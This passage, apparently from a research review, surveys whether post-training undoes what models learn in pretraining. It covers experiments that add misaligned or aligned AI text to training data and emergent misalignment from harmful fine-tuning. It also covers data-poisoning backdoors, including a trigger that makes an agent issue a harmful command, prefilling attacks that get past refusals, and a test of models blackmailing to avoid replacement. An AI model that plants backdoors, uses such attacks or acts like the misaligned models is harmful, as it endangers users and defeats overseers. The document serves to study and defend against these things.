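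| Aligned text throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Aligned text in midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
| Aligned text after midtraining | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

With the same system prompt, the post-trained model that had been pretrained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time on the article questions, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on aligned text throughout. Post-training therefore did not erase the effects of training on text about AI.

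Some of the improvement in the table comes from the system prompt rather than from training. With only "You are an AI assistant" as the system prompt, which is closer to what the base models were given, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 41 percent of the time and the filtered model 31 percent. Under this prompt, post-training lowered the unfiltered model's rate by about four points and left the filtered model's rate unchanged. The rate for the model with aligned text throughout rose from 9 to 12 percent.

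The Geodesic team plausibly attributes the small effect to a mismatch between the safety examples, which taught the models to handle toxic or dangerous requests from users, and the scenarios, which were about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. The experiment is therefore a weak test of how much post-training can repair.

Post-training reduced the effect of filtering out the AI text but did not eliminate it. On the article questions, the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models was 14 points before post-training and 4 to 10 points after it, depending on the system prompt. The gap nearly disappeared only when both models were also trained on the aligned documents.

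### Misaligned text early and late in training

Post-training more than halved how often the model trained on misaligned text throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action. Before post-training, this model did slightly worse than the unfiltered model. Afterward, it chose the misaligned action 21 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model, and it did better with all four system prompts tested. These results suggest that a filter that lets through text about misbehaving AI might even make post-training more effective.

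Inserting misaligned documents late gave the opposite result. Models that saw them only during or after midtraining remained worse than the unfiltered model, although post-training shrank the gap from 22 to 29 points down to 6 to 11 points.

Two models read the same half a billion tokens of misaligned text in midtraining. One had also read five billion tokens of it during pretraining, yet it ended with half the other's rate of misaligned choices. The Geodesic team suggests that early exposure to bad behavior makes that behavior easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues found with 4chan text. The content of the documents may also contribute. Each one explains why the AI rejected the other option, so a document about a bad choice also describes the good one. A model that reads enough of them may learn to tell the two apart, and later training could build on that.

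Neither explanation accounts for the sharp drop in this model's rate of misaligned choices during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining (about 8.4 billion tokens), when the share of misaligned documents hadn't changed. The team has no explanation for this and found no obvious mistake in its setup. It also trained each model only once, because a full run costs about $35,000. Another run with a different random starting point might give a different result, so the benefit of early misaligned text is still tentative.

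If the timing effect is real, developers should worry more about harmful documents in midtraining data than about those in pretraining data. The midtraining data is also about a tenth the size, so a stricter or more expensive filter would cost less there. However, misaligned documents made up 1 percent of the data in the experiment and all made a similar point, whereas the documents a filter misses are likely to be fewer and more varied.

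Adding aligned text late in training provides the best evidence that a model's disposition can be repaired without retraining from scratch. Half a billion synthetic tokens after midtraining, less than 0.1 percent of the total, lowered the unfiltered base model's score from 45 percent to below 1 percent. After post-training it scored 9.4 percent, almost the same as the model trained on eleven times as much aligned text from the start. The team paid language model providers about $500 to generate a billion tokens of such text. *Announcing Geodesic Research* says the group is moving away from full pretraining runs because midtraining is enough.

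### What the list of AI terms removed

The filter for AI text was deliberately crude. The team wanted it to catch all 230 labeled documents about misaligned AI or other hostile non-human minds while removing less than 10 percent of the data. The filter removed any page that contained a term such as "large language model" or the name of a major AI company, and any page that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous". It flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data and 7.9 percent of the midtraining data. The removed pages included a news report on a public hearing about the ethics of military AI and a podcast transcript in which the guest speculated about war between humans and an equally intelligent species.

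The team replaced the removed documents with repeats of documents that had passed the filter, so both models trained on the same number of tokens. After post-training, average accuracy on seven general benchmarks was 0.48 for the filtered model and 0.49 for the unfiltered one. Both scored 0.53 on MMLU, which tests school and university subjects. The largest difference was on a test of understanding the letters in words, where the filtered model scored 0.28 and the unfiltered one 0.33. Adding aligned text throughout pretraining lowered the average more than filtering did, to 0.45. With one run per model, differences this small may be due to chance.

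The benchmarks show that a filter can remove a lot of harmless text without much damage to general ability, but none of them focuses on the subject the filter targeted. A model that had read almost nothing about machine learning might do badly on questions about it with little change in its average benchmark score. The team didn't measure any such loss or try to restore the removed knowledge, so the experiment doesn't test the part of the claim about knowledge.

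It does provide another example of over-removal changing a model's disposition. The team gave the models a multiple-choice personality test and told them to answer as an AI. The filtered base model chose more manipulative, narcissistic and callous answers than the unfiltered one. The team suspects that the filtered model had learned little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers were closer to random. Most of these differences disappeared after post-training. As with OpenAI's image generator, later training could correct a skewed default without restoring any of the removed documents.

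### Harmless and harmful fine-tuning afterward

To test whether the results would hold up after benign fine-tuning, the Geodesic team also trained the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. At every point the team checked, the models chose the misaligned action about as often as they had at the end of post-training, although some earlier research suggests that models tend to revert to behavior learned in pretraining.

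Maini and colleagues found the opposite with refusals, which their models partly lost after fine-tuning on harmless math problems. One possible reason is that post-training had hardly changed the rates of several Geodesic models, so they had little improvement to lose. The models trained on misaligned text are a better test, because post-training had lowered their rates considerably, and their improvement also survived. However, part of the new training data used the same multiple-choice format as the test, and the team didn't check whether the models would still behave well in conversation.

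Harmful fine-tuning gave a very different result. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave in many unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The team fine-tuned its four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for dangerous sports, then asked them open questions about other subjects and had another language model grade the answers. All four became misaligned with every dataset, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model pretrained on aligned text and then fine-tuned on the financial advice recommended "absolute censorship".

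Good pretraining text gave the models a better starting point but didn't protect them from bad examples seen later. Removing the text about AI systems didn't protect them either. A developer who filters pretraining data carefully still has to check the post-training data, where a much smaller amount of harmful text can change the model's behavior broadly.

Later training may be able to repair emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), researchers made models misaligned by fine-tuning them on trivia or code, then realigned them. The realignment worked better on OpenAI's full GPT-4.1 than on the two smaller versions. This shows that a bad disposition learned late in training can be reversed, but the study didn't test one learned in pretraining.

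Members of the Geodesic group have since tried to prevent the problem during midtraining. Young describes giving a 120-billion-parameter model documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a special mode, indicated by a new marker. The aim is to keep any misbehavior the model learns later within that mode. O'Brien, who worked on both *Alignment Pretraining* and *Deep Ignorance*, called the early results of this line of work "modestly positive".

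### Larger models and more realistic tests

In the two-choice test, the model answers one question by picking a letter, which is simpler than the behavior developers care about, such as carrying out a plan, using tools or keeping up a deception. The synthetic documents also closely resemble the test scenarios, and the same language model wrote the article and textbook questions. The effect seems to depend on this resemblance, because in Geodesic's experiments the models improved much less when the added text was instead 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI companion, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn*. The post-training also left out reinforcement learning, which leading developers use heavily.

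OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is a partial replication that addresses several of these limits. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Geodesic's aligned documents and another on the same amount of its misaligned documents. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

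Of the three models, the aligned-text model did best on the two-choice questions and the misaligned-text model did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study and mostly vanished on tests that were less like the documents. The researchers also used seven tests of chat behavior, including one in which the model could blackmail a person who threatened to replace it. The aligned-text model did better on blackmail, the misaligned-text model did better on a test of concern for human well-being, and the two were similar on the other five. Both were at least as good as the model that had read neither kind of text. On tests where the model worked as an agent, such as coding tasks it could only pass by cheating, the three models' averages did not differ significantly.

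These results suggest that training without any safety data can remove most of the harm from misaligned text. Scores on six of the seven chat tests improved as reinforcement learning went on. Alternatively, the documents may never have affected behavior far from their own subject, so there was little to repair. OpenAI's researchers also warn that such documents might make a model better at noticing that it is being tested. If so, good scores would not show that the model behaves well outside tests.

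The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that post-training influences a model's alignment much more than pretraining does. OpenAI's results fit this view, but they are less decisive about pretraining text that a filter misses, because OpenAI added its documents after pretraining and its researchers say that adding them earlier might have a more lasting effect.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested timing more cleanly by keeping the amount of added text equal. They had a language model write short comments on about 10 percent of the pretraining documents, in the voice of an assistant with a fixed set of principles. They then pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only in midtraining.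 After the same post-training, the first model made better choices in moral dilemmas that its training hadn't covered, and gave truthfulness and justice the highest priority. The second did no better on the dilemmas than models trained without the comments.

Early comments had an advantage on the dilemmas of about 4 percentage points in a smaller model (1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens) and 19 points in the larger one. Late comments were enough to make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Minder and colleagues also trained a model that learned nothing from harmful documents, which made up 5.5 percent of the tokens. It was easier to jailbreak than any of the models trained with comments, and it showed no improvement on the dilemmas.

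This seems to contradict the Geodesic finding that late text works almost as well as early text. The tests may explain the difference, since Geodesic's documents closely matched its questions, while the dilemmas were unlike the comments. Late training may teach a model what to do in familiar situations without changing how it behaves in new ones. No experiment has yet compared the two methods on the same tests.

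In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied how easily post-training overrides a disposition learned from documents. They used models with up to 110 billion parameters and an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The documents described the AI as either following a charter of fairness rules or saving money. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, a model trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time.

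The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the AI clearly put money first, and the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. When a model had been trained on the money documents, 164 examples of following the charter reduced how often it chose the cheapest crew from 92 to 46 percent. These results support the claim that post-training can suppress a disposition, since a few clear demonstrations can override a great deal of earlier text, but they also mean that a few bad examples can undo a good disposition.

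The documents had more lasting influence on behavior the fine-tuning didn't demonstrate. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples showed the AI following five of the charter's seven rules. The largest model followed the other two 53 percent of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents and 19 percent if it had not. A developer can't demonstrate good behavior in every situation, so a disposition learned from documents the filter missed could persist in situations the demonstrations don't cover. The Geodesic models may be an example, since their safety training covered harmful requests and barely changed how often the unfiltered model made misaligned choices.

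Even where a few examples reversed the model's choices, they didn't remove what it had learned. The model that now put money first could still describe the charter and said it preferred following rules to making a profit, about as often as before. Baines and colleagues saw something similar when they used reinforcement learning on a model that reasons before it answers. The model often used the charter's ideas to narrow down its options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

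## Experiments with a small share of planted documents

The 4chan and Geodesic experiments added harmful text at shares of about 1 percent or more, which is more than a good filter would leave. In data poisoning studies, researchers deliberately plant harmful documents in training data at shares of 0.1 percent or less, about what the middle threshold leaves in the invented collection.

Planted documents also allow a cleaner test, because researchers choose how many to add and what they teach, whereas nobody has a full list of what a real filter missed. The researchers then post-train the model on data without any planted material. If the finished assistant shows the planted behavior and a model pretrained without the documents never does, post-training has failed to suppress something the model learned in pretraining.

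Filters can also miss planted documents in practice. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tracks text planted on web pages through the crawling, extraction and filtering that produce training data, and some of it can get through.

Most of these experiments plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the model's input contains a particular cue, called a trigger.

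### Four planted behaviors

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues ran the first experiment that followed planted documents from pretraining through post-training. They pretrained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them from planted documents. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using conversations that taught the models to be helpful and to handle harmful requests safely.

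The researchers planted four behaviors, each in a separate set of models. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt (which can expose private instructions) or comply with harmful requests. The fourth needed no trigger and was a bias toward one of two competing products, or toward the wrong answer in a factual comparison, such as which of two rivers is longer.

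Three of the four effects were still measurable after post-training. Some models answered up to 100 percent of prompts with gibberish when the trigger was present, but produced no more gibberish than models trained on clean data when it was absent. When a handwritten attack was used to extract their prompts, models with more than one billion parameters repeated more of them than clean models did. The planted bias also lasted, for both products and facts.

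The backdoor for harmful requests did not last through post-training. An automated classifier judged the models with this backdoor to be no less safe than clean models, although the trigger often made them produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which saw only about 5 percent of a full pretraining dataset, were too weak to give a coherent harmful answer. A more capable model might have kept the behavior, so this is only limited evidence that safety training removes it.

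The researchers repeated the gibberish experiment with fewer planted documents to find the smallest share that works. A share of 0.01 percent worked about as well as 0.1 percent, and the effect survived post-training even at 0.001 percent, or one million tokens out of 100 billion.

### The number of documents or their share

The 4chan experiments couldn't separate the share of toxic text from its amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that whether a backdoor works depends on the amount. They pretrained 72 models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones more data, up to 260 billion tokens. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

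A likely reason is that ordinary web text almost never contains the trigger, so more of it neither teaches nor corrects the behavior. Toxicity is different because every civil page is an example of writing without abuse. The result therefore doesn't show that a fixed number of abusive documents that the filter missed would make a model of any size abusive.

The 250 documents also faced an easier test than the ones in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish at the end of pretraining. They did test how well a planted behavior withstands more clean text, by teaching a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger and then continuing pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The behavior weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the planted documents had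 been spread through the training data.

In an appendix, Souly and colleagues report that their planted behaviors did not survive post-training. They don't consider the matter settled, because they used small models and supervised fine-tuning. They point to an earlier Anthropic experiment in which backdoors persisted through post-training, especially in larger models, although those researchers had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning rather than in pretraining.

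### A planted command in a software agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behavior in agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands on the user's computer. The planted documents linked a trigger to one harmful command. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, again with planted documents at 0.1 percent, and repeated each run with three random starting points.

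Post-training was clean and had three stages. Supervised fine-tuning used about 135,000 examples, half of them command-line tasks, plus about 15,000 safety conversations. DPO used about 9,400 pairs of answers about safety, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks. The team then gave each model about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger and sampled 32 responses to each. They counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if the command appeared in at least one response, because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and a single success could be enough.

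The table shows the results for the more effective of two triggers, in percent. Some of the planted documents stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, and others gave examples of an assistant issuing the command.

| Parameters | Statements, at least once in 32 tries | Range over three runs | Statements, single try | Examples, at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.5–30.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
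| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 24.4–83.5 | 10.9 | 0.3 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 87.9–96.7 | 50.9 | 3.2 |

The figures for 32 tries look much worse than the single-try figures, but they can't be calculated from the single-try average. If the middle model had a 10.9 percent chance of issuing the command on every try, it would do so at least once on 1 − (1 − 0.109)³², or 97.5 percent, of prompts. The actual figure was 51.9 percent, so the behavior was concentrated in some prompts and some of the three runs. One run of the middle model issued the command in 1.5 percent of single tries and another in 25.7 percent, although they differed only in their random starting point.

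Clean post-training made the behavior more frequent. In the largest model, the rate over 32 tries was 30.2 percent after pretraining, 92.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues attribute the jump to the test's format, a conversation with an assistant, which the model learned only during supervised fine-tuning. This fits Rathi and Radford's description of post-training as a stage that brings out what a model has already learned in pretraining.

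Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. The post-trained models never issued the command on 300 command-line prompts without the trigger. At 4 billion parameters, the models trained on planted documents averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model.

The rates rose with model size for both triggers, but with the weaker trigger they reached only 10.5 percent in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Other planted behaviors follow this pattern less clearly. Zhang and colleagues saw it for prompt repetition but not for their other three effects, and the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment was about equally strong at every size. Nobody has run the experiment on a model as large as those that leading developers release.

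The post-training also used far fewer conversations and preference pairs than Geodesic's. More clean training might have weakened the behavior, but the largest model's rates barely changed during DPO and reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear that more of the same data would have helped.

Smaller amounts of planted text had much less effect. With the weaker trigger and one run at each share, the largest model issued the command on 20.0 percent of prompts at a share of 0.1 percent, 0.8 percent at 0.01 percent and 1.4 percent at 0.0005 percent. The rise at the smallest share is probably noise. With 250 planted documents, no model of any size issued the command after post-training, whichever trigger the researchers used. The 250 documents that sufficed in Souly and colleagues' experiment therefore do not show how many are needed to plant a more complicated behavior that lasts.

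Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would have to catch nearly all planted documents, but their own figures are more encouraging. Cutting the share of planted documents from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, as a filter that caught nine in ten would, lowered the rate from 20.0 to 0.8 percent. A filter might catch fewer, however, because documents that calmly state a supposed fact contain little that a toxicity or quality filter looks for.

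### Statements and examples

The planted statements had far more effect than the planted examples, which is surprising because the examples looked much more like the situation the agent would later face. Hu and colleagues propose that an example teaches a pattern of response, which clean conversations can overwrite, while a statement teaches something closer to a belief about what a situation calls for. In their account, clean post-training teaches the model to use its tools but doesn't correct the belief, so the model can still act on it.

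The evidence for this explanation is indirect. On the same test, the largest model trained on examples issued the command on 0.0 percent of prompts at the end of pretraining, compared with 30.2 percent for the one trained on statements. The examples may have taught the behavior less well, so post-training had little to remove. Behavior learned from examples can also survive post-training when it is simple. Zhang and colleagues planted example conversations, and their models still produced gibberish and repeated prompts after DPO.

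Even so, the result makes dispositions harder to separate from knowledge. Issuing a command when a cue appears is a disposition, but here it depended on one specific piece of information. A document that a filter misses can therefore change what a model does even if it contains no example of bad conduct. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the model lost a disposition but kept the related knowledge, since it could still describe the charter it had stopped following.

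*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) shows that a false claim can affect a model's general behavior differently depending on how the training data presents it. The researchers fine-tuned models on two datasets that taught the same claim. Models became less misaligned when the data described a world in which the claim was true, and more misaligned when they learned to state the claim without coming to represent it as true. Neither dataset looked more harmful, and none of the screening methods tested predicted which would do more damage. Because the resulting misalignment was broad and needed no trigger, ordinary benchmarks could detect it after training, unlike the command in Hu and colleagues' agents.

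### Where clean training did remove a backdoor

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Corrupting 2 percent of the refusals (about 90 examples) made the models comply with more than 90 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean DPO or clean reinforcement learning then reduced that rate to nearly zero at every model size. In the smallest model, clean DPO reduced it to zero even when 4 percent of the refusals were corrupted.

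The researchers say that the later training deactivated the backdoor without eliminating it. They base this mainly on reinforcement learning guided by corrupted preference data. In the larger models, neither the corrupted refusals nor the corrupted preferences had much effect alone, but together they brought the harmful behavior back. This shows that later training can preserve a backdoor if it rewards the same behavior. Because there was no clean training between the two corrupted stages, the result doesn't show that a backdoor remains in the model, inactive, after clean training.

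Another of their experiments did include such a stage. They planted the backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model, applied clean DPO and then ran the corrupted reinforcement learning. This time the harmful behavior did not return. Clean DPO may therefore have removed more of the backdoor than the word "deactivated" implies, although a stronger attempt might still have revived it.

Sanderson and colleagues' result probably differs from Hu and colleagues' more because of the subject of the later training than because of its method. Both teams ran DPO on preference pairs from the same public collection, in which the better answer handles a harmful request more safely. Sanderson and colleagues had planted a habit of complying with harmful requests, which those pairs correct directly. The planted command in Hu and colleagues' agents came after ordinary requests, which the pairs don't cover. Zhang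 and colleagues also used this collection, and the only behavior their post-training overwrote was compliance with harmful requests.

The stage at which the researchers planted the behavior could matter too. Sanderson and colleagues did not test documents planted in pretraining, and a few dozen corrupted refusals may have a weaker lasting effect than 100 million tokens of pretraining text. Even so, the Geodesic models, which had no backdoor, showed the same mismatch between safety training and the behavior being tested.

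A developer who doesn't know what the planted behavior is can't write data against it, but may be able to remove it indirectly. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter agent that had an unknown backdoor, fine-tuned it to have a second, known one, and then trained the known one away. Adding the second backdoor erased the first in more than half of 115 experiments, and training the second away removed the first in nearly all the others. The unknown backdoor never survived intact when its trigger was of the same general type as the known one's, so in this experiment too, later training worked best on behavior similar to what it targeted. Traces of the trigger remained inside the model. The researchers had also planted these backdoors by fine-tuning, so the method may work less well on behavior learned in pretraining.

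### How far ordinary misses resemble planted text

Unlike the harmful documents a filter ordinarily misses, planted documents all make the same point, and nothing in the clean data contradicts them. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) measured the effect of consistency in *Layer of Truth* by continuing to pretrain models on a mixture of true and false versions of the same facts. When the false versions made up 50 to 100 percent of the mixture, the models switched to the false answer on more than 55 percent of questions. A few missed pages with a false claim about a well-known subject would make up far less than half of the text about it, because the rest of the web repeats the truth.

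Planted documents are therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical miss, particularly for toxic rants. A huge amount of civil text dilutes the influence of a missed rant, and developers include plenty of examples about abuse in post-training. The backdoor results are weak evidence on whether post-training can suppress insults, and the 4chan experiments are better evidence.

A hazardous manual resembles planted text more closely. Few pages describe a particular dangerous procedure, they tend to agree because the procedure works, and ordinary web text is unlikely to contradict them. Post-training only teaches the model to refuse, so it doesn't correct the procedure. The comparison is imperfect because a handful of missed manuals is far fewer than the roughly half a million documents that reliably planted the command, and because a model needs to learn more from a manual than a single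 association.

The developer also knows what to look for with ordinary misses, unlike with backdoors. It can test the model for the kinds of harm the filter was meant to catch, such as insults or weapons knowledge, and write post-training data about them. But if the filter misses a kind of harm that nobody had in mind, as the word list for C4 did with racist text, the post-training data will probably have the same gap unless someone checks for that harm separately.

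## What post-training changes inside a model

Post-training usually stops a model from answering harmful requests, but a little training on harmless data can make it answer them again, as happened when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned their models on school math. To find out why, several teams compared models before and after post-training, token by token or, in small networks, neuron by neuron. They found that post-training mostly changes when a model uses what it learned in pretraining and leaves much of that learning in place.

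### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied two open models with 7 billion parameters in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The models were Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, each in base and post-trained versions. The researchers gave them 330 harmful requests from 11 categories of misuse and had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge the answers. The post-trained Llama model began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1 percent of the requests, and the post-trained Gemma model began with "I am unable" for 96.7 percent.

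These openings alone can prevent most harmful answers. The base Llama model gave a harmful answer to 68.6 percent of the requests. Starting its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and letting it continue reduced the rate to 2.1 percent, and for the base Gemma model the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. Neither model had received any safety training, but both had learned from refusals in their pretraining data how to continue one. Post-training can therefore make a model look safe just by making it start with a refusal.

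To test whether post-training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured how far the two versions of a model differ at each position of an answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

*D*ₖ = Σ *P*ₖ(*w*) · log( *P*ₖ(*w*) / *Q*ₖ(*w*) ), summed over every token *w*.

*P*ₖ(*w*) is the probability that the post-trained model gives token *w* at position *k*, given the request and the answer so far, and *Q*ₖ(*w*) is the base model's probability for the same token. The divergence is 0 if the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. If the base model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the post-trained model gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is 2.22. If the post-trained model's probabilities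 are instead 0.15 and 0.85, the divergence is 0.01.

Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to all 330 requests and measured the divergence between the post-trained and base models at each token. In both model families, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterward. Once a harmful answer is under way, the post-trained model continues it much as the base model would. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

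One explanation for why post-training mainly changes the start of a model's answers is the training data. People who write example conversations don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the grader scores answers the model wrote itself, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, there are hardly any harmful answers left to penalize. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training pushes the first factor to 0, the product is 0 even when the second factor is still 1.

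Anyone who can supply the first tokens of the model's answer can get around this protection. When Qi and colleagues started the post-trained Llama model's answer with five tokens of a harmful one, the attack success rate was 42.1 percent, and with 40 tokens it was 57.0 percent. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the model's predictions for the first tokens most, because those were furthest from the new data. Fine-tuning on 100 such examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5 to 87.9 percent in six steps.

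### Training the model to recover

If post-training affects only the first few tokens of an answer, developers can try to extend its effect to later tokens. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. Half the time, training used a refusal from the first token. Otherwise, the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers. The table shows attack success rates for the post-trained Llama model, in percent.

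| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer started with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Answer started with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, same 330 requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, a second set of requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varying the randomness of the output, same 330 requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varying the randomness of the output, another set of requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The treatment hardly affected general usefulness. In a comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred the Llama model's answers 51.8 percent of the time before the treatment and 49.5 percent after it. The treated model also lost less of its safety during benign fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning still worked on it, though often less well.

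Qi and colleagues also tried protecting the first tokens during later fine-tuning. Their method multiplies the training signal at each token position *t* by a weight:

*w*ₜ = 2σ(*β*ₜ*Δ*ₜ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

*Δ*ₜ is the log-probability that the original post-trained model gives the training token minus the log-probability that the model now in training gives it, and *β*ₜ sets how strict the protection is. The two models are identical at the start, so the weight is 1 and fine-tuning proceeds as usual. The weight shrinks as the token's probability rises above its original value. The researchers set *β* to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and to 0.1 after that. When a token has become 2.7 times as probable as it was originally, its weight is 0.24 if it is among the second to fifth tokens and 0.95 if it comes later.

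With this protection, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the Llama model's attack success rate to 4.6 percent instead of 88.9 percent. Fine-tuning on summaries of conversations raised it to 3.2 percent instead of 23.4 percent, and the model's summaries were nearly as good as without the protection. The protection only works if the developer runs the fine-tuning, because someone who has the model's parameters can leave it out.

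### Wrappers around intact abilities

The divergence shows that two versions of a model behave alike after the first few tokens, but not what changed inside the network. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using networks small enough that the researchers knew which abilities each one had. In one experiment, they pretrained a network to count how often certain letters occur in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b occurred exactly once more than a, so a network that could already count a could get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

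Networks that had rarely practiced counting b in pretraining took this shortcut. They answered correctly only when the strings kept the pattern, and they seemed to have lost the ability to count a. But deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability, and a simple classifier could still recover the number of a's from the networks' activations. Jain and colleagues call the small added part a wrapper because it transforms the output of an old ability without changing the ability itself.

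Further training also removed wrappers quickly. Fine-tuned networks relearned the original counting task within 100 to 3,000 steps, while a comparison network that had never learned it needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate (larger adjustments at each step). However, fine-tuning changed how the network processed the string, instead of just adding a wrapper, when it used a higher learning rate and data that didn't reward the shortcut.

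Jain and colleagues then tested small language models that write simple children's stories. They pretrained the models to include features such as a plot twist on request, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They compared these with a model pretrained on data that contained no stories with twists. This resembles the choice between filtering out harmful documents before pretraining and suppressing what a model learned from them afterward.

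The fine-tuning that worked best cut the share of stories with a twist to 12 percent, the same as for a comparison model that had never seen one. The researchers then trained both kinds of model to write twists. After 30 steps, the models with suppressed twists wrote them in 44 to 56 percent of stories and the comparison model in 31 percent. After 300 steps, the figures were 69 to 81 percent and 44 percent. After 3,000 steps the gap was gone, with 75 to 81 percent for the suppressed models and 81 percent for the comparison model. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 16 stories, so the figures are rough.

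The suppressed models therefore relearned faster, as the wrapper explanation predicts. The comparison model eventually wrote twists as often as the other models, which is mildly encouraging for repairing over-removal. But its prediction error on stories with twists never fell as low as theirs, and the result may not apply to factual knowledge, because a plot twist is more like a storytelling habit than a body of facts.

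### A detour around toxic features

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked inside a language model trained on real web text, the medium-sized version of GPT-2, to see how DPO makes it less toxic. Part of each layer of such a model works like a large set of switches. Its output is

Σ σ(*x* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ, summed over all switches *i*,

where *x* is the model's current internal state and σ is a function that stays close to zero for negative inputs. Each vector *v*ᵢ pushes the output toward certain words, and the matching vector *k*ᵢ determines how strongly it does so for a given state. Each of the model's 24 layers has 4,096 of these pairs.

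The team trained a probe to recognize toxic comments and looked for the vectors *v*ᵢ that pointed in the same direction as the probe. Many of them pushed the model toward obscenities or insults. On prompts chosen to draw out extreme toxicity, subtracting just one of these vectors from the model's final internal state reduced the toxicity of its output from 0.453 to 0.305 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers then applied DPO, using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of the same sentences. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs, and toxicity fell to 0.208. But the toxic vectors were practically unchanged, and every set of parameters the researchers compared pointed in almost exactly the same direction before and after training (a cosine similarity above 0.99). Many tiny changes across the earlier layers had together shifted the internal state *x* so that it no longer activated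 the toxic vectors.

To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues made seven of the toxic switches easier to turn on and changed nothing else. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model still predicted ordinary text as well as it had after DPO. Toxicity could not have returned this way if DPO had erased the switches.

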